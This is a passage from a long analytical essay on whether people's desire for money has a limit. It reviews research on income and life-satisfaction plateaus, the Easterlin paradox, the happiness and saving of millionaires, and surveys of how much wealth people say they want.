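More consistently, the thresholds lie near the top of the local range of incomes. In eight of the nine regions, between 0.3 and 2.5 percent of people were above their region's threshold. Perhaps people judge their incomes against those of their compatriots, so people in richer places need a higher income to feel they have enough. Or perhaps the curves stop rising wherever the data run out. Neither explanation suggests that people have no use for more goods beyond some fixed amount.

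### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin observed that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but that a country's average happiness does not necessarily rise as it grows richer. He thought growth failed to raise happiness at any level of income, because people's aspirations rise as fast as their incomes. Many people have read his observation as evidence of satiation, but he did not claim that there was a threshold. People whose aspirations rise with their incomes still want more, and would still benefit if their incomes rose faster than their aspirations. They are insatiable in Bain and Bongiorno's sense, because new wants replace the ones that are met.

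Germany fits the paradox well. Germain reports that average life satisfaction there was broadly the same in 2020 as in 1984, despite a large rise in living standards. France is a weaker example. *In France, life satisfaction is the same as it was 10 years* (Duée, Gleizes and Solard, 2025) puts the average at 7.2 out of 10 in 2023, little changed since 2014, but incomes in the French survey hardly grew during the 2010s.

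Stevenson and Wolfers have argued since 2008 that countries become more satisfied as their economies grow. A 2026 study by Oparina and colleagues, including Layard, who had once proposed the $15,000 threshold, partly supports both sides. They followed 106 countries from 2009 to 2019 and compared each country with itself in other years. Across all the countries, doubling income per head was associated with a rise of about 0.4 points in life satisfaction, which contradicts the Easterlin paradox. The link was clear in poor countries but not statistically significant in the 28 rich ones.

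That last result is weak evidence that growth does nothing for rich countries. The estimate for them was larger than the estimate for poor countries, at 1.21 points per unit of log income against 0.89, but its margin of error ran from about −0.3 to 2.8. After adjustment for population make-up, health, social support, freedom, generosity and corruption, the rich-country estimate fell to 0.27, with a range from about −0.6 to 1.1. Both ranges include zero, but they also include 0.4, which Oparina and colleagues found when they compared richer and poorer individuals.

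It is also unclear whether researchers should adjust for health and the other social conditions. If national wealth pays for better health care, adjusting for health removes part of the effect of wealth. But leaving out institutions wrongly attributes their effect to income if good institutions make a country both richer and happier. When rich countries are compared in the same years, the adjustment cut the estimate from 1.14 to 0.22. Institutions may therefore explain much of the steep slope that Stevenson and Wolfers found among rich countries.

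Defenders of the paradox reply that it concerns the long run, and that a decade of data mixes growth with recovery from recession. Oparina and colleagues describe work by Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor, who compared longer trends and found that happiness rose more in faster-growing countries. When they left out countries emerging from communism, the link weakened in one dataset and disappeared in the other. By 2026, there was good evidence that growth raises life satisfaction in poor countries, while the data for rich countries were compatible with either a substantial benefit or none.

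### A scale with a fixed top

All these studies measure satisfaction on a scale that ends at 10, which could create a plateau where none exists. Germain tested for this with a model that treats an answer of 10 as "at least this satisfied" and sets no upper limit on satisfaction. The French threshold rose only from about €28,000 to €29,000, so the scale's limit does not seem to explain the plateau.

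A harder problem is that the top of the scale may move, which researchers call rescaling. The ladder question defines 10 as the best possible life "for you", which Deaton called "a shifting standard that will move upwards with rising living standards". If a 10 meant a house with indoor plumbing in 1960 and a great deal more in 2010, people could be much more satisfied than their grandparents and still give the same answer.

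Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, contrast rescaling with Easterlin's explanation, often called the hedonic treadmill. In his account, rising aspirations cancel the gain in satisfaction. With rescaling, satisfaction rises and people rate it by a stricter standard. Reported scores are flat in both cases, but only in Easterlin's account has growth failed to make people more satisfied.

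To estimate how far the scale has moved, Prati and Senik used surveys that asked people to rate both their present life and their life some years earlier. Suppose people rated their lives at 6 on average five years ago. Today they again say 6, but rate their life five years ago at 5. If they remember correctly, the life they once called a 6 is now a 5 on their scale, so the scale has become stricter. If the whole scale has shifted by one point, today's satisfaction is 7 in the old units (6 + 1). If the bottom has stayed fixed and the scale has stretched, it is 7.2 (6 × 6/5). Linking such comparisons over many years gives a corrected satisfaction series.

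Prati and Senik assembled ratings for the United States from 1959 to 2008. The reported scores show no lasting rise, but the corrected series rises with income per head. How closely it does so depends on whether they assume the scale shifted or stretched. The method also gives believable results in a crisis. Ukrainians reported about the same life satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion, while the corrected index fell. Most people whom Prati and Senik asked directly said their own idea of a 0 or a 10 had changed somewhat.

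The correction depends on people's memory of how satisfied they were. Easterlin thought that people asked about their past satisfaction recall their past circumstances instead and judge them by today's standards. Someone who remembers a smaller flat and a lower salary would then give the past a low score even if they had been just as content. In an earlier paper, *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?* (2020), Prati and Senik found that more than 50,000 British, French and German respondents understated their past happiness on average, and treated this as a bias in recall. Their newer method allows for memory errors but assumes that the average error is the same however far back people look. They tested this by asking people to recall their past incomes, but recalling an income is not the same as recalling a feeling. They accept that the treadmill and rescaling would produce the same data, and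 present the corrected series as what follows if rescaling is the right explanation.

Some evidence counts against strong rescaling. A contributor to the online discussion *Shifts in subjective well being scales* points to a German survey in which people chose, from nine drawings, the line that best matched how their satisfaction had changed over the years. Their choices closely matched the ratings they had given at the time. If people had been raising their standards, many with flat ratings should have chosen a rising line. Such a test could still miss a slow drift in standards, which over fifty years could hide a large gain in satisfaction.

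Rescaling is mainly a problem for comparisons over time, since people interviewed in the same year have lived through the same changes. But it could also affect the income thresholds if people adopt stricter standards as they become richer. Prati and Senik cite a study of people who had entered a lottery for the right to move to New Zealand. The winners' real incomes rose substantially and they placed themselves higher than before they moved, yet they did not report greater well-being. The researchers attributed this to rescaling, although a hedonic treadmill could also explain it. If rich people in general rate their lives more strictly, that accounts for some of the flattening at high incomes.

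## The very rich: satisfaction, saving and giving

The surveys behind the disputed plateaus contain few rich people. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*, noted that only one of 31 studies of income and well-being in an earlier review included anyone earning more than $150,000 a year. If money has a satiation point far above ordinary incomes, researchers have to look for it among people with millions. They can ask these people how satisfied they are and look at how much of their money they spend, keep and give away.

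### Millionaires and ordinary earners

In 2024 Killingsworth added two older surveys of wealthy people to his data. According to Knowledge at Wharton, he compared the life satisfaction of more than 33,000 employed American adults with that of millionaires from around the world and of people on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. On a scale from 1 to 7, people with low incomes averaged just above 4 and the wealthy close to 6. Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) gives an average of about 4.6 for people earning around $100,000, and CBS News' *Yes, money can buy happiness* gives one above 5 for people earning about $500,000.

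The gap in life satisfaction between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people on middle and low incomes. Killingsworth concluded that people on middle incomes are far from the point where more money stops raising satisfaction, though he thinks an extra dollar raises it less for the rich.

The wealthy side of the comparison is small, at about 2,200 people according to the magazine Money. Nearly all of them come from one survey that Donnelly and colleagues had analysed, of 2,129 people in 17 countries with at least $1.5 million each. The rest come from *Happiness of the Very Wealthy* (1985), for which Diener, Horwitz and Emmons wrote to 100 people on the 1983 Forbes list and received 49 replies.

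As a group, the millionaires were more satisfied than Killingsworth's Americans with incomes above $500,000. Higher income alone does not explain this, since at least three-quarters of the millionaires reported personal incomes below $500,000, and more than a third reported less than $50,000. Perhaps owning millions gives people a security that a high salary does not, but Killingsworth told CBS News that it is an open question how wealth and income combine.

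The groups also differ in ways besides wealth. Killingsworth's volunteers had a median age of 33, while the millionaires were mostly middle-aged and 79 percent of them were married. Married millionaires were more satisfied than unmarried ones. Three-quarters of the millionaires lived outside the United States. The survey questions also differed, although Bloomberg describes them as "virtually identical". The millionaires rated how far they agreed with the statement "All things considered, I am satisfied with my life", whereas the people on the Forbes list rated how satisfied they were, from "not at all" to "extremely much". Someone who is fairly satisfied might strongly agree with the statement without being extremely satisfied, so the millionaires' scores may be a little too high for the comparison.

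The Forbes study avoids some of these problems, because Diener and colleagues put the same questions to 62 people chosen at random from telephone directories in the same areas. The wealthy averaged 4.77 for life satisfaction and the others 3.70 on a scale from 0 to 6, equivalent to 5.77 and 4.70 on a scale from 1 to 7. The comparison group had an average family income of $36,000, or about $100,000 in recent money, and its score is close to the 4.6 that Killingsworth found at that income. The two surveys therefore seem reasonably comparable, and the gap of about one point is good evidence that people with fortunes of $125 million or more rate their lives more highly than ordinary people do.

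The two groups differed less clearly in their feelings. The wealthy said they were happy 77 percent of the time, against 62 percent in the comparison group. They reported fewer negative feelings, but their positive feelings were not significantly stronger. Of the study's five measures, life satisfaction, which Killingsworth also used, showed the largest gap relative to the spread of answers. Age makes these results harder to interpret, because the wealthy were 20 years older on average and both positive and negative feelings weaken as people age. When asked how happy they were, 37 percent of the wealthy scored below the comparison group's average. One man with a large self-made fortune said he could not remember ever having been happy.

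Half of the people on the Forbes list who received the questionnaire did not return it, and contented people may have been more willing to respond. Even if the sample is representative, neither study shows that money caused the difference.

Killingsworth's comparison gives stronger support to the claim that life satisfaction is higher beyond $500,000 than to the claim that it keeps rising among the very rich. The people on the Forbes list averaged 5.77, no higher than the millionaires' 5.82. Half of the millionaires had less than about $3 million, while $125 million in 1983 was worth nearly $300 million by the time the millionaires were surveyed, about a hundred times as much. Among ordinary earners, satisfaction rises by roughly 0.2 points for each doubling of income. At that rate, a hundredfold difference in wealth should add more than a point, which would take the average past the top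 of the scale.

The lack of any rise could indicate satiation, but it could also come from the different wording, the small Forbes sample or the scale's upper limit. In The Hustle's *How much money does happiness cost in 2026?* (2026), Killingsworth says that as far as he can tell "more is more", but he will next study whether a person can be too rich.

### Differences among millionaires

Donnelly and colleagues could look for a plateau more reliably because they compared millionaires who had answered the same question. A research firm had surveyed two groups for a financial institution in 2012 and 2013. In the first group, people with $3 million to $7.9 million were no more satisfied with life than those with $1.5 million to $2.9 million. People with $8 million to $14.9 million were more satisfied than those with $1.5 million to $2.9 million by 0.15 standard deviations. For people with $15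 million or more, the difference was 0.10 and not statistically significant.

The second survey asked 2,026 people with at least $1 million to rate their happiness from 1 to 10. Only those with $10 million or more were significantly happier than those with $1 million to $1.9 million, by 0.16 standard deviations. The averages for all four wealth groups ranged from 7.72 to 8.03, so people with at least five times as much money were happier by at most about 0.3 points.

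Donnelly and colleagues concluded that the curve does not fully flatten, but that more wealth may bring more happiness only at very high levels. The first conclusion is reasonable, although the evidence for it is thin. In drawing the second, they read too much into the wealth bands. If happiness rose very slowly and steadily with wealth, the surveys would miss the small differences between neighbouring bands and find significant differences only between bands far apart. The second survey found this pattern, so we need not suppose that anything changes at $10 million.

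The source of the money was about as closely related to happiness as the amount. Millionaires who named more unearned sources of wealth (inheritance or a spouse) were slightly less happy in both surveys. The measure is crude because it counts sources rather than dollars. If someone inherited nine-tenths of a fortune but also mentioned savings, investments and property, only a quarter of their sources would count as unearned. People who make their own fortunes may also differ from heirs in temperament or ability. Still, if the difference is real, some of the satisfaction that goes with wealth comes from having earned it.

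The second survey also asked people who rated their happiness below 10 how much more wealth would raise it by one point. The most common answer, from 37 percent, was that no increase would. Another 22 percent said they would need to double their wealth, and 18 percent said they would need to increase it by half. Donnelly and colleagues point out that "no increase" could mean either that a person had enough or that the sum required was unrealistically large.

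People who had rated themselves at 8 or lower, and who thought more wealth could make them happier, were then asked how much they would need to reach a perfect 10. About 27 percent chose ten times their current wealth, 25 percent five times and 23 percent double. The answers were similar at every level of wealth, so people with $10 million wanted far larger sums than people with $1 million. These figures exclude people who had already said no increase would help, so they do not describe millionaires in general.

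The millionaires' predictions look much too optimistic, since the richest group had at least five times as much wealth as the poorest and was barely happier. Donnelly told PsyPost that millionaires underestimate how much happier even a bit more money would make them. His own data suggest that they overestimate it, because people with somewhat more wealth were no happier than those with less.

### Saving at high incomes

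Killingsworth argues, as Spalding (2024) reports in *Money Can Buy Happiness, And There's No Upper Limit On How Much*, that a complete plateau would mean either that rich people cannot work out what would make them happier or that nothing would. Another possibility is that they want money for purposes that have little to do with their own satisfaction. Smeets, Whillans and colleagues found in *Time Use and Happiness of Millionaires* that wealthy people in the Netherlands spend as much time working as everyone else. Economists have studied the related puzzle of why the rich save far more than standard theory predicts.

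In the standard life-cycle model, people save while they work in order to spend in retirement. If everyone has the same isoelastic utility function, a household with ten times the lifetime resources of another will spend ten times as much at every age and save the same fraction of its income. Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004), in *Do the Rich Save More?*, illustrated this with a rich and a poor household that each save 12.5 percent of their income when young and spend 16 percent more than their income when old.

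Among real households, those with higher incomes save a larger share of them. Dynan and colleagues followed American households from 1983 to 1989 and measured each household's saving rate as the growth in its wealth divided by its income. Among people in their forties, the median rate was 1 percent in the bottom fifth of the income distribution, 24 percent in the top fifth and 51 percent in the top 1 percent, though the last figure has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. This measure counts rises in share and property prices as saving, even when households set no money aside. In a different survey, a measure that left out most such gains still rose from 1 percent in the bottom fifth to 14 percent in the top fifth.

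In the 1950s, the economist Milton Friedman proposed that people with high incomes save more because many of them are having an unusually good year and set aside the extra for worse ones. To test this, Dynan and colleagues sorted households by signs of their long-run income, such as education and earnings in other years. Saving rates still rose from about zero in the bottom fifth to more than 25 percent in the top fifth.

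Using newer American data, Straub (2019), in *Consumption, Savings, and the Distribution of Permanent Income*, estimated that consumption is about 0.7 percent higher when the lasting part of a person's earnings is 1 percent higher. Someone who permanently earns ten times as much as another person therefore consumes about five times as much. Consumption rises more slowly than income, but it shows no sign of levelling off within the range of the survey.

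The rich may save a larger share of their income than the poor because government support discourages the poor from saving, rather than because the rich have run out of things to buy. In one simulation by Dynan and colleagues, uncertainty about future income and medical bills makes the poorer household save more than the richer one. If the government guarantees everyone a minimum level of consumption, the poorer household stops saving, because the guarantee protects it and any savings would reduce the help it receives. The richer household still saves 17 percent of its income.

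American history also counts against the idea that people save whatever is left once they have enough. Incomes in the United States rose enormously over the twentieth century, but Dynan and colleagues note that the national saving rate did not rise. If some fixed level of consumption were enough, a growing share of the population would have passed it and the saving rate should have risen. People on middle incomes today consume more than many rich people did a century ago, yet they do not save as the rich did. Either new goods have created new wants, or people judge what is enough by what those around them have.

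### Reasons for keeping a fortune

The life-cycle model fails most clearly for the richest 1 percent. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, found that it predicts far less wealth than they hold, even if it assumes that they are very patient and save against misfortune. It also predicts that they will spend down their fortunes in old age, but American surveys from 1983 to 1995 showed no noticeable decline. Retired people who want to spend everything before they die can buy an annuity, which pays an income for life. Among households over 65, annuities and home equity made up about 55 percent of wealth on average, but only 10 percent among the richest 1 percent. The richest might have been keeping money available for medical emergencies, though few emergencies would use up a fortune of that size.

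Carroll doubts that the very rich save mainly for their children. In a 1992 survey, only 2 percent of the richest households called leaving an inheritance their most important reason to save, and only 4 percent put it among their top five, though people may not describe their motives accurately. If most rich people saved for their children, those without any should spend more and leave less. But almost none of the wealthy elderly people without children said they usually spent more than their income, though this sample was small. Among Americans who died in 1982 and whose estates paid tax, those without children left about as much on average as those with children.

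Carroll proposed instead that people value wealth itself or something that comes with holding it. In his model, a person divides lifetime resources between consumption and wealth they never spend. The elasticity of marginal utility is 2 for consumption and 1 for wealth, so extra consumption loses its value faster. The person consumes until one more dollar spent adds only as much utility as one more dollar kept. With consumption c and unspent wealth a, this happens when 1/c² = 1/(1 + a), which gives a = c² − 1.

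| Consumption | Wealth kept | Share of resources kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 99 | 91% |
| 100 | 9,999 | 99% |

People with resources of 1 or less keep nothing, because consumption is worth more to them than wealth. The very rich keep almost everything. Their consumption keeps rising, but consuming 10 already gives them nine-tenths of all the utility they could gain by consuming more than 1. The utility from wealth has no ceiling, so a person like this would still want more money even when close to satiated with consumption.

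Carroll supports the idea with remarks by rich people. The oil magnate H. L. Hunt, then the richest man in the world, said that someone with $200,000 a year was for practical purposes as well off as he was. Spending a great fortune is also hard. In the 1990s, when Bill Gates was worth about $40 billion, Carroll calculated that at a 10 percent annual return, Gates would have to spend more than $10 million a day to stop his wealth from growing.

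How far consumption levels off depends partly on what counts as consumption. Carroll counts only services and nondurable goods, and treats houses, art, jewellery and sports teams as wealth, although their owners may buy them to enjoy. Some of what looks like a desire for wealth may therefore be a desire for very expensive things.

Carroll knew that economists can explain any behaviour by assuming that people enjoy it. He argued that his formula stands for several motives. Some rich people treat money as a way of keeping score in work they enjoy, while others want to rank above their rivals. Business owners may want control, which they lose if they sell or give away their shares. A philanthropist may be building up a larger sum to give. All of these people save at high rates, so economists cannot infer their motives from their saving.

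Data on the wider economy do not separate the motives either. Luo, Nie and Zou (2021), in *Wealth in the Utility Function and Consumption Inequality*, show that a desire for wealth as an end in itself lowers interest rates. But Straub predicts that interest rates will fall as inequality rises, and he does not assume that anyone wants wealth for its own sake. In his model the rich save for spending later in life, which could include medical treatment, their children's education or charity.

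The timing of gifts is more informative. Andrew Carnegie gave away more than 90 percent of his fortune before he died, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to keep it for its own sake. Many others wait until death to give. In the United States, donors who give while alive can deduct the gift from their taxable income and see what it achieves, according to a Jotwell review of work by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow. People who wait lose both advantages, so they presumably get something from keeping the money, even if only protection against unexpected costs.

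Kaplow's *Utility from Accumulation* shows that a love of holding wealth can increase giving in the long run. People with this motive consume less and give less during their lives, so they leave more when they die. A large charitable bequest is therefore weak evidence that its donor built up the fortune to give it away.

These motives have different limits. Someone who saves only so that their children can live well needs no more once the children have enough for that. Someone who wants to be richer than a rival needs more whenever the rival gets richer. A philanthropist can keep using money as long as other people need it, even if they want little more for themselves.

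## Surveys that ask people how much they want

Many millionaires say they would need several times their current wealth to be perfectly happy. People who have never been rich might also want more as they get more, or might have a fixed idea of what is enough. Researchers have studied this by asking people how much money they would like, which goods they want but lack, and how much happiness or health would be ideal.

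### A lottery for an ideal life

Bain and Bongiorno asked their question about an "absolutely ideal life" in 42 community samples on six continents, and told people not to worry about whether it was realistic. They presented the money as a prize in an imaginary lottery. Bain (2022), in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, explains that people might have asked for less if they had pictured how they would get a large sum, perhaps through long hours, risky investments or crime.

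Participants chose one of eight lotteries, all with the same chance of winning. The prizes started at $10,000 and rose tenfold at each step to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. Bain and Bongiorno reasoned that anyone with unlimited wants would choose the $100 billion.

Fewer than a quarter of participants did so. The share ranged from 8 to 39 percent across the 33 countries, with Indonesia at the top and the United Kingdom below 20 percent. In 86 percent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in a few, including India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less.

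People who chose the top prize tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence. Gender, education and social class made no meaningful difference. The top prize was more popular in countries where people emphasize the group more and accept inequality more readily. Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* (2022) names China as an exception, because few people there chose the top prize even though the country scores high on both traits.

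A country's level of economic development was unrelated to how much its people wanted. This could still be consistent with the finding that life satisfaction stops rising at higher incomes in richer countries. The incomes at which it stops rising differ by a factor of three or four at most, and a difference of that size could easily go undetected when a question's answer options are ten times apart. Prices also affect the comparison, since $1 million buys more in India than in Britain.

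### How far to trust the chosen sums

Satiation alone does not explain why anyone turned down the larger prizes. A person who needs only $10 million could accept $100 billion and give the rest away. People who chose less must have thought that a huge fortune would harm them or that taking it would be wrong, or they were answering a slightly different question, about how much an ideal life would cost.

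There is some evidence that people expect vast wealth to bring harm. Haesevoets, Dierckx and Van Hiel (2022), in *Do people believe that you can have too much money?*, asked 1,504 people in five studies to imagine winning jackpots of different sizes. The happiness people expected rose with the size of the win up to a point and then fell. Believing that vast wealth brings trouble is different from having no use for more goods. The belief may also be mistaken, since the very rich people who answered surveys were more satisfied than others.

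The choice was also hypothetical, so people gave up nothing by turning down a fortune, and some may have done so to avoid seeming greedy. Few people can picture what they would do with $1 billion, let alone $100 billion. When people are unsure, they often pick an option near the middle, and $10 million was the fourth of the eight prizes. A list that started at $1 million might have produced larger answers.

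Choosing the top prize is an equally rough sign of unlimited wants. Someone who would be content with $50 billion had to choose between $10 billion and $100 billion. People who chose the top prize were also more likely to say they would use the money to help others, although they ranked helping others no higher among their values than others did. If they were sincere, some may have wanted little more for themselves.

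Even if we take the answers at face value, the limit is very high. At a 4 percent return, $10 million yields $400,000 a year, more than twice the income of nine in ten households in Killingsworth's American phone data. Bath Spa University calls such sums relatively moderate because they have to last a lifetime. It calculates that the fortune of the world's richest person, then over $200 billion, could give more than 200,000 people their ideal lives, but this is true only if each person needs $1 million, and at $10 million each the fortune would be enough for 20,000.

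In *Limited and unlimited wants examined*, Lindahl (2022) suggested that the results might make a more sustainable future possible. But giving $10 million to everyone on Earth would take about $80,000 trillion, roughly 800 times what the world economy produced in 2022. A limit that high would barely reduce the strain that unlimited wants would put on the planet's resources.

The survey is good evidence against the textbook claim that everyone wants as much money as possible. But it is weak evidence that people would stop wanting more once they had the sum they named, since some people who already had $10 million wanted far more.

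### The ten goods

When the lottery study came out, economists told Bain that Easterlin had already shown that wants are insatiable. Easterlin's evidence came from polls by the Roper organisation, which showed Americans a list of about 25 things and asked which were part of "the good life – the life you'd like to have", and then which of these things they already had. Easterlin counted ten expensive goods on the list: a home, a yard and lawn, a car, a second car, a vacation home, a swimming pool, travel abroad, a colour television, a second colour television and really nice clothes.

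Easterlin (2001) argued in *Income and Happiness* that people start adult life wanting much the same things, and that their wants then grow in proportion to their incomes. He used this to explain why people do not become happier over their lives as their incomes rise, just as he had earlier explained why whole countries do not. In a 1976 survey, high-school students who planned to attend a four-year college rated an average of 4.5 out of 12 goods as important, and so did those who did not plan to. Among adults under 30 in 1978, people with higher incomes owned more of the ten Roper goods but did not want more of them.

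To see what happened later in life, Easterlin compared the 1978 poll with one from 1994. The table shows how the average number of goods changed for two generations, each split by schooling.

| Born | Schooling | Rise in goods wanted | Rise in goods owned | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–64 | More than 12 years | 1.4 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| 1950–64 | 12 years or less | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
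| 1935–49 | More than 12 years | 1.3 | 1.0 | +0.3 |
| 1935–49 | 12 years or less | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.5 |

Wants grew almost exactly as fast as possessions in the younger generation and somewhat faster than possessions in the older one. Easterlin concluded in a later book that the gap between what people want and what they have stays the same as their incomes rise. According to Bain, he put the gap at about two goods.

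### The re-analysis and the choice of subsample

Bain objected that Easterlin chose age groups and years without a clear reason, used education in place of income although the polls recorded income, and treated some statistically insignificant results as findings. The last objection is fair. If rising incomes drive wants, richer people should want more goods than poorer people by middle age. The correlation between income and the number of goods wanted was 0.08 for the younger generation in 1994, which is significant only at the lenient 10 percent level, and 0.14 for the older one. Even in the older generation, income accounts for about 2 percent of the variation.

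The other two complaints are weaker. Roper interviewed different people each time, so Easterlin could follow a generation only by matching an age group in 1978 with an older one in 1994. He sorted people by schooling because it rarely changes after early adulthood. If he had sorted them by income, the high-income group of 1994 would have included many people who had been in the low-income group of 1978.

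Bain and Bongiorno reanalysed the polls in 2024, using data from all 11,865 participants over 16 years, including their reported incomes. About a third of participants had no unfulfilled wants among the ten goods, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average.

These results are compatible with Easterlin's. Suppose that in 1978 a poor person wants six of the goods and owns three, while a rich person wants six and owns five. By 1994 each owns two more but wants eight, so the poor person still lacks three goods and the rich person one. A researcher will find that money reduces unmet wants when comparing the rich with the poor, but not when comparing 1994 with 1978.

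Plagnol and Easterlin (2008), in *Aspirations, Attainments, and Satisfaction*, used nine of the polls, from 1978 to 2003, with more than 17,000 adults of all ages, and counted the goods that people wanted but did not have. Better-educated people wanted slightly more goods than others did, but the difference in what they owned was larger, so they came closer to having what they wanted. Later generations owned more than earlier ones had at the same age, but their wants had grown even more, so they lacked more of the goods they wanted.

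The comparison between generations bears more directly on whether new wants replace old ones, but it is less reliable. A person's age and year of birth together determine the year of the interview, so a statistical model cannot fully separate the effects of growing older, belonging to a later generation and living in a later year without extra assumptions.

Easterlin also cites work by the sociologist Lee Rainwater that does not depend on any list. Between 1950 and 1986, the income Americans thought necessary to get along rose in the same proportion as actual income per person. This is better evidence that standards rise with prosperity, but it concerns the minimum people think they need rather than how much they could want.

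### The limits of a fixed list

Anyone who owned all ten goods counted as having no unmet wants, even if they also wanted a yacht. Richer people own more of the listed goods, so the number of unmet wants counted would tend to fall with income even if richer people's wants never ran out. The limited list also undermines Easterlin's constant gap, since a person who owns nine of the ten goods can lack only one.

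The list also leaves out quality. A bungalow and a mansion both count as a home, so someone who wants to move from one to the other appears to have what they want. Easterlin similarly acknowledged that students from better-off families might have a different kind of house in mind when they answered. Berggren, in *Happiness, Higher Wants, and Policy Evaluation*, treats wanting better versions of things as central to how wants develop. In his theory, people who pursue higher standards also judge what they get more strictly, so each improvement satisfies them only briefly.

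Unmet wants can also disappear because people give up on them. About nine in ten young adults in the Roper polls wanted a happy marriage, but no more than about six in ten people had one at any age, and fewer wanted one as they aged. Plagnol and Easterlin suspect that people stopped wanting one because they were disappointed. Some of the people with no unmet wants for goods may likewise have stopped hoping for things they could not afford.

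The gap seems to measure something that matters to people. Young men lacked more of the goods they wanted than young women, but from about age 45 women lacked more. In a separate survey, young men were also less satisfied with their finances than young women, but from about age 41 women were less satisfied.

Bain and Bongiorno also looked at two items on the Roper list beyond the ten goods: "a lot of money" and a job that pays much more than average. Only about half of people included either in their idea of the good life. This shows that many people do not aspire to great wealth, but a person can leave out "a lot of money" and still want more than they have.

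The share of people who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. Bain attributes this to Reagan-era economic policies, which he thinks left people to rely more on their own money. The timing fits his explanation, but it also fits Easterlin's, since Americans were becoming richer over the same period.

Bain says that journals resisted publishing the re-analysis, mainly because insatiability is a foundational principle of economics and only very strong evidence could overturn it. He says he asked editors and reviewers for evidence of insatiability, and none of them supplied any. Reviewers also called the list of ten goods a fundamental flaw because people might want things that aren't on it. Bain considers this a double standard, since journals had published Easterlin's work with the same list. The list cannot show that people are satiated, as the reviewers argued, but Bain is right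 that it cannot show they are insatiable either.

### Ideal levels of happiness, intelligence and life

Money is mostly a means to other things, and people might want a limited amount of it while wanting as much as possible of those things. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Hadley Cantril asked people in 14 countries to describe the best possible life for themselves. Easterlin reports that about three-quarters mentioned their standard of living or other material circumstances, half mentioned family and a third mentioned health. *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) found that people place some of the highest marginal utilities on family well-being, financial security and health.

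In *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (2018), Hornsey, Bain and colleagues tested whether people want the maximum amount of the things they value. They surveyed 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, and then 5,650 people in 27 countries. Participants chose their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100, and wrote down the IQ they would choose and how long they would like to live.

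On average, people chose 70 to 80 percent of the maximum. In the first survey, more than a third wanted complete health, but fewer than one in ten wanted complete happiness. The average ideal IQ was about 123, where 100 is the population average. Half of the participants wanted to live to 90 or less if they aged normally. When Hornsey and colleagues offered them an imaginary pill for eternal youth, the median ideal lifespan rose to 120 years, and 29 percent wanted to live forever.

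Some of these limits may come from how the questions were asked. The top of the happiness scale meant "only happiness, no sadness ever", which a person might reject because they would want to grieve for a friend. The diagram shown with the IQ question labelled 130 as above average and stopped at 160, which may have kept answers low.

The health answers are harder to accept as true ideals. Most people chose less than complete health, and it is hard to see why they would if they could have it without giving anything up. Perhaps they thought about what was realistic despite the instructions, or avoided the end of the scale out of habit. Either tendency could also explain some of the modest answers about money.

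When the question included the youth pill, which removes one drawback of a long life, the typical answer rose by 30 years. Many people who had seemed to want only 90 years had wanted to avoid decrepitude. Similarly, people who turn down $100 billion might accept it if they could be sure that it would not change their friendships or endanger their family.

Hornsey and colleagues expected more moderate ideals in countries shaped by traditions such as Buddhism, Confucianism and Hinduism, which they call holistic cultures. In the second survey, people there chose an average of 72 across the five scales, compared with 78 elsewhere. Their median ideal lifespan with the youth pill was 100 years, compared with 150 elsewhere.

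People in some Asian countries tend to avoid the ends of scales, which could produce such a gap. Hornsey and colleagues replied that the difference also appeared in ideal lifespans, which people wrote in rather than marked on a scale, and that it did not appear when people rated the ideal society. Indonesia and the Philippines, which are Asian but not holistic in this sense, also had some of the highest ideals of the 27 countries. Scale use therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference between cultures, though it could still have lowered the average everywhere.

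The distinction might also explain why few people in China chose the $100 billion prize while many in Indonesia did. Both countries are collectivist and accept inequality, but only China belongs to the holistic group. Two countries are too few to establish the explanation.

Hornsey and colleagues had also asked about ideal annual income, but did not report the answers because some people seemed to have given weekly or monthly amounts. Incomes in different currencies were also hard to compare. Bain and Bongiorno's fixed list of lottery prizes avoids the confusion over time periods, but gives much coarser answers.

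### Whether having more leads to wanting more

In research published in 2020, the psychologists Zhechen Wang, Jolanda Jetten and Niklas Steffens found that richer people want wealth more than poorer people do. Wang describes the research in an article for SPSP, a professional society for social psychologists. The researchers asked more than 1,000 Americans how far they agreed with statements about money, such as "I would like to be wealthy". Agreement rose with both income and social class. The same pattern appeared in data on more than 150,000 people in 78 countries and regions.

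People who care about money may work harder to get it, so richer people could want more money even if wealth had no effect on wants. Wang and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which participants imagined starting a new life in a fictitious society called Bimboola. They randomly assigned people to a wealthy or a less wealthy group and had them choose a house, a car and a holiday. The wealthy group chose among mansions, sports cars and luxury trips, while the other group's options included shabby houses and half a day of window-shopping. Afterwards, the wealthy group expressed a stronger desire for wealth.

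The wealthy group also agreed more with statements such as "My wealth defines who I am", and Wang thinks this is why they wanted more. Random assignment rules out differences between the two groups from the start. But choosing imaginary mansions for a few minutes is very different from owning one for years, and may only have made luxury more appealing for a moment.

The statements are also ambiguous for someone who is already rich. A millionaire who agrees with "I would like to be wealthy" may want another million or only to stay a millionaire. This could explain why Bain and Bongiorno found no link between social class and choosing the top prize, even though Wang and colleagues found that richer people had a stronger desire for wealth.

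The fall in unmet wants among Americans with higher incomes is also consistent with Wang's results, because people can want nothing more on a list of ten household goods and still value wealth for what they think it shows about them. *Restless in an Unequal World* (Wang, Jetten and Steffens, 2022) found that economic inequality also strengthens the desire for wealth and status. If so, how much people want depends partly on how unequal their society is, and raising everyone's income might not bring them any closer to having enough.

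## Working hours, lottery prizes and cash grants

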